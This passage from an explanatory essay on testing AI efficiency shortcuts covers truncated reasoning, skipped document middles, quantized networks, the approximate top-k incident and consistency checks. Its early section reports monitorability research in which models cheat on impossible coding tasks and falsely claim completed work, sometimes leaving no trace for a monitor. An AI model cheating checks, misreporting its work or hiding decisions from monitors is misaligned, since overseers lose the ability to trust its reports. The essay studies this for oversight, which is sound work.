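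Some of this loss follows from the design, because a rule that checks only whether an answer is ready does nothing to preserve the argument for it. PUMA, which was not one of the four rules, examines the reasoning itself. In its designers' tests, a language model rated PUMA's shortened chains slightly higher than full ones for justification (54.8 against 51.8) and slightly lower for completeness (64.8 against 67.6). It may therefore be possible to remove repetition without removing the explanation, though no independent test has yet confirmed this.

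An overseer may also read the reasoning to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how well a monitor, usually another language model, can do this. In one, a model gets a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly. If its program passes the checks anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect this.

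In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and random guessing scores 0.25. Scores generally rose as the reasoning got longer, and were quite low when it was short or when the monitor saw only the model's actions and final answers.

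Whether a monitor catches misbehaviour depends on the kind of misbehaviour as well as the length of the reasoning. When tools failed and a model falsely reported that it had completed the task, the monitor often found no evidence of the lie in the reasoning. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a lie is simple enough to need no written reasoning. A monitor should work better on misbehaviour that takes planning, because the model is more likely to write the plan down.

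These experiments varied how much effort a model put into its reasoning but did not cut chains short, so they are only indirect evidence about stopping rules. A model at low effort writes a short but complete chain, while a stopping rule removes the end of a longer one. If a model tries to solve an impossible task honestly and decides to cheat only after failing, evidence of that decision would appear late in the chain. Stopping before then might prevent the cheating, or the model might cheat in its answer without having written down the decision.

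OpenAI found two ways to recover some of the information that short reasoning leaves out. One is to replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller model at higher effort. The smaller model can be nearly as capable and much easier to monitor, but it uses more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The other is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and let the monitor read the reasoning the model writes before replying. Follow-up questions helped most at low effort. They helped less when the monitor saw only the replies, so the useful evidence was mostly in the new reasoning, which a stopping rule could also cut short.

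*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of most of the test data in April 2026. An outside overseer could therefore run many of the same tests on a model with and without a stopping rule.

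## Turning a shortcut's design into tests

An overseer who knows how a shortcut works can use its design to choose test cases:

1. List the system's shortcuts.
2. Write down each shortcut's justifying assumption and its trigger, if it has one.
3. Negate the assumption by describing inputs for which it would be false.
4. Create inputs that fit this description and set off the trigger.
5. Run the system on them with the shortcut on and off, and compare the answers.

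For null-move pruning, the assumption is that some legal move is at least as good as passing, and negating it gives zugzwang.

### An assistant that skips the middle

Suppose an assistant answers questions about documents. If a document has more than 8,000 words, the software saves computation by giving the model only the first 4,000 and last 4,000 words. The reference computation is the same model reading the whole document. The trigger is a length of over 8,000 words, and the justifying assumption is that the omitted middle would not change the answer.

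The middle of a document can change the answer if it contains the only mention of a fact or an exception to an earlier rule. It also matters when the question asks for a total, or whether the document mentions something at all. To test exceptions, the overseer could take a lease that requires two months' notice, add a clause in the middle that requires three months from anyone who has lived there for over five years, and ask how much notice a tenant of six years must give.

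| Lease | Predicted answer, shortcut on | Predicted answer, shortcut off |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 words, exception at word 6,000 | Two months (wrong) | Three months |
| 12,000 words, exception at word 2,000 | Three months | Three months |
| 7,000 words, exception at word 3,500 | Three months | Three months |
| 12,000 words, no exception | Two months | Two months |

The second and third leases are controls. If the assistant gets those wrong too, it has trouble with exceptions in general, and the shortcut may not be the cause. The first and last leases are identical once the software has removed the middle, so the assistant cannot reliably answer both correctly. The overseer can show this by comparing the shortened texts, without running the model.

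Random testing could easily miss this failure. If one question in 200 depends on the middle of a long document, a set of 100 random questions has a 61% chance of including none. But the targeted test doesn't show how often the failure occurs in use. If answers were spread evenly through documents, the missing part would contain a third of them in a 12,000-word document and 80% in a 40,000-word one. Important points often come at the beginning or end of real documents, so the overseer would need a sample of real questions to estimate the rate.

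Language models choose tokens partly at random, so each test needs several runs. Ten runs per setting are enough to notice a fall from 90% correct to 10%. Reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes nearly 700 runs per setting, which is one reason small losses from global shortcuts are hard to find.

Engineers use a similar method, failure mode and effects analysis, on machines and factories. They list the ways each part could fail, score each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to notice, and often multiply the scores to decide what to deal with first. For the assistant, a missing fact may be fairly harmless if the model replies that it can't find the answer. A missing exception is harder to notice, because the remaining text supports a confident wrong answer, so it deserves testing first.

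### Software that searches for disagreements

Several research tools automate the last two steps for compressed networks. *DiffChaser* (Xie et al., 2019) points out that the original test set easily misses small differences between a network and its compressed version. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2021), three networks with 8-bit weights disagreed with their originals on at most 0.62% of test images.

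Tian and colleagues' tool, DFLARE, starts with an image that a network and its compressed version label the same way, and keeps altering it until the labels differ. It favours alterations that push the two sets of output probabilities apart or produce new outputs. In one example, the original network correctly labels two altered handwritten digits as 4, while the quantized version labels them as 9 and 6. Tian and colleagues tested 21 pairs of networks, covering pruning, quantization and distillation. DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image, after an average of 25 queries. DiffChaser needed over 3,600 and sometimes failed to find one.

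This success rate shows that disagreements exist close to ordinary images, but users may rarely encounter them. *DiverGet* addresses this by searching only distortions that occur naturally in remote-sensing images. The tools also find only individual disagreements, so someone still has to work out what they have in common. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) found more disagreements on data unlike the training data, and on inputs where the two most probable labels had similar probabilities. The second result matches the role of answer margins in the fragility profiles of language models.

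Disagreements can be hard to fix even after they have been collected. Retraining on them had limited success in that study, and a small repair network that Tian and colleagues trained removed at most 48% of them. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) instead tries to prove that the error from quantization stays within a chosen bound. A proof covers every input in the range it considers, including those a search could miss.

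None of these searches starts from the shortcut's design. The closest automated method tests compilers, which translate code into machine instructions and rewrite it to run faster. Each rewrite, or optimization, is a shortcut that applies only to code of a certain form. *WhiteFox* (2023) describes a tool in which a language model reads the source code of an optimization and writes programs that should trigger it. In a test on the widely used compiler LLVM, the tool triggered 6.5 times as many optimizations as the competing tools and found six bugs. One bug caused a crash only if a program used a large enough index into a huge array, which random programs would rarely do.

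Newer models have made this kind of search much more productive. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, reports spending over $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that examined LLVM's code. The agents found hundreds of plausible bugs, including many that would make a compiled program give wrong results. Compilers are a favourable case because their optimizations are written in code that people can read.

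### Checks that need no reference answer

The two leases that look identical after shortening show that an overseer can sometimes prove an error without a reference computation. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) develop this idea for systems whose answers people can't verify. They look for inputs whose correct answers must have a known relationship, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, a team's chance of winning a tournament can't exceed its chance of reaching the final. If a system's answers break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong.

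The tests used Leela Chess Zero with 400 visits per position. Its scores run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Each check makes a change that should leave the score the same, except that the sign reverses when the change switches sides.

| Change | Positions | Score differs by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
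| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate. The first row has the highest rates partly because Fluri and colleagues recorded the largest difference among several versions of each board. They also generated those boards artificially, and such positions are rare in master games.

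Some of these rules test a shortcut directly, even though they come from chess rather than the program's design. For example, after a forced move, the same 400 visits start one ply further into the game. If the score changes a lot, the first search probably stopped too soon. Giving Leela eight times as many visits cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the worst positions found so far, revealed up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

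A consistency check doesn't show which answer is wrong or which part of the system caused the error. It also misses consistent errors. For example, a Go network that misevaluates a ring of stones will probably make the same mistake on a rotated board.

### The approximate top-k bug

In August and September 2025, a shortcut contributed to weeks of complaints about Anthropic's Claude models. To choose each token, the software picks at random from the most probable candidates, which together account for 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Finding those candidates exactly requires sorting probabilities spread over tens of chips, so Anthropic used a faster operation called approximate top-k on Google's TPU chips. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company accepted that this operation might make mistakes among the least probable tokens. Such mistakes matter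 little because the model almost never picks those tokens.

Instead, the operation sometimes dropped the most probable token. If that token had a probability of 95%, the software then had to choose among tokens with a combined probability of at most 5%. The error occurred only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

A second shortcut had helped to hide the problem. The model computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster, so different operations could give different results for which token was most probable. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for tokens that disappeared when the software was set to always choose the most probable token. In late August 2025, they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, and its removal exposed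 the bug in approximate top-k.

User complaints led to the investigation, but the pattern was confusing because two other bugs overlapped with the top-k bug. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The top-k bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

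Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test that scores only the final answer will miss a bad token if the model corrects itself later. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problem occurred.

Anthropic withdrew the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the bug there. It then switched to exact top-k, which it found was no longer too slow to use, and moved more of the calculation to 32-bit numbers. A regular review of the system's shortcuts might have revealed earlier that the original reason for this one had largely disappeared.

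Nobody could have predicted this bug from the design of approximate top-k, because the operation did not work as designed. But the assumption suggests an obvious test, which is to run the exact and approximate versions on the same probabilities and check that both keep the most probable token. This takes far less compute than running a model on a benchmark, and it can catch errors that a benchmark would miss because the model later recovers.

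InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of such small tests and by Anthropic's plan to rely on more evaluations of the whole model. Roune, who led the software for one generation of Google's TPU chips, also thinks the operation was new and had too little testing. But a test of the operation alone might have passed, since the bug depended on the surrounding operations. The comparison would have had to run inside the production software at many batch sizes, and adding it could have made the bug disappear.

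### Shortcuts that outsiders cannot see or switch off

An outside overseer can list only the shortcuts a company discloses and compare only the settings it lets users change. For a language model, the most useful facts would be the number of bits per weight, whether the model was distilled from another, the default reasoning effort, and any rules for deleting or reusing text. If a company tests the original weights but serves a quantized copy, its published scores may not apply to the version people use. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a similar gap for Claude Fable 5, where scores measured without safeguards apply to a version the public can't use.

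Companies disclose little in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates developers on how much they reveal about their models and practices. Stanford (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the criteria also changed. It also reports that disclosure depends mainly on what each company chooses to reveal. These averages cover many topics, so they are only indirect evidence of how much companies disclose about efficiency shortcuts.

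A company's own staff may not be testing what users receive. While Anthropic was investigating the 2026 problems with its programming assistant, an unrelated change to how the assistant displayed reasoning hid the caching bug in most command-line sessions. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. It found the harm from the word limit by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and comparing the results with and without each line. It later ran a check that outsiders without the code could not repeat. Given the faulty code change and the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the caching bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

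Some shortcuts are triggered by the model's own decisions rather than by a rule in code. With adaptive thinking, Claude decides how much to reason on each turn. After a user complained about invented details, bcherny, writing for the team behind Anthropic's programming assistant, examined five transcripts. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up a version number, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages, even though the user had set the effort to high. The turns with extensive reasoning were correct.

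Five transcripts from one user are weak evidence, but they suggest testing requests that look routine yet depend on an exact detail. The overseer can't tell from the design what triggers the shortcut, but can record when it is used. This system also had a switch that replaced adaptive thinking with a fixed budget, so the overseer can compare results with adaptive thinking on and off.

### Shortcuts that interact

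Testing each shortcut separately can miss failures that occur only when two are combined. Suppose a model needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem and its quantized version needs 4,500. A cap of 4,000 tokens doesn't affect the original model, and the quantized model succeeds without a cap. With both shortcuts on, the cap cuts off the quantized model's reasoning before it finishes.

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that quantization lengthens reasoning. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models with 2-bit and 16-bit weights under caps of roughly 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. In one case, a larger cap left accuracy almost unchanged but made the reasoning much longer, and a growing share of the text came after the model had first given an answer. A test with a short cap therefore hides much of the extra length and exaggerates the savings from quantization.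 A cap may also remove mostly useless text, so combining it with quantization doesn't always lower accuracy.

The result can reverse if the limit is on time. In the example above, suppose the original model writes 50 tokens per second and the quantized one writes 100. The original needs 60 seconds and the quantized version 45, so only the quantized version finishes within a 50-second limit. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a quantized model could match the original given the same reasoning time, because it could write more. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the limit is on tokens or time before predicting what the combination will do.

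Ten shortcuts that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations. Testing with all of them off, each one on alone and each pair on together takes only 56 tests, but misses any failure that needs three or more shortcuts on at once. That limit matters because the top-k incident involved an approximate operation, a change of precision and the removal of a workaround.

### When the comparison is impossible or misleading

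Some reference computations, such as a full search of a chess game, take too much computation to run. An overseer then has to use consistency checks or cases small enough to solve exactly, such as the Go endgames that exposed KataGo's errors. A longer search is only a partial substitute, because it made some of KataGo's endgame choices worse.

An on/off comparison also can't reveal an error that both versions make. KataGo and the vision transformer, for example, would often have agreed that a doomed ring was safe. Likewise, if the model overlooks the lease's exception even when it reads the whole document, both runs will answer "two months" and the comparison will show no problem. The overseer would still notice the error, because whoever added the exception to the lease knows that the answer is three months.
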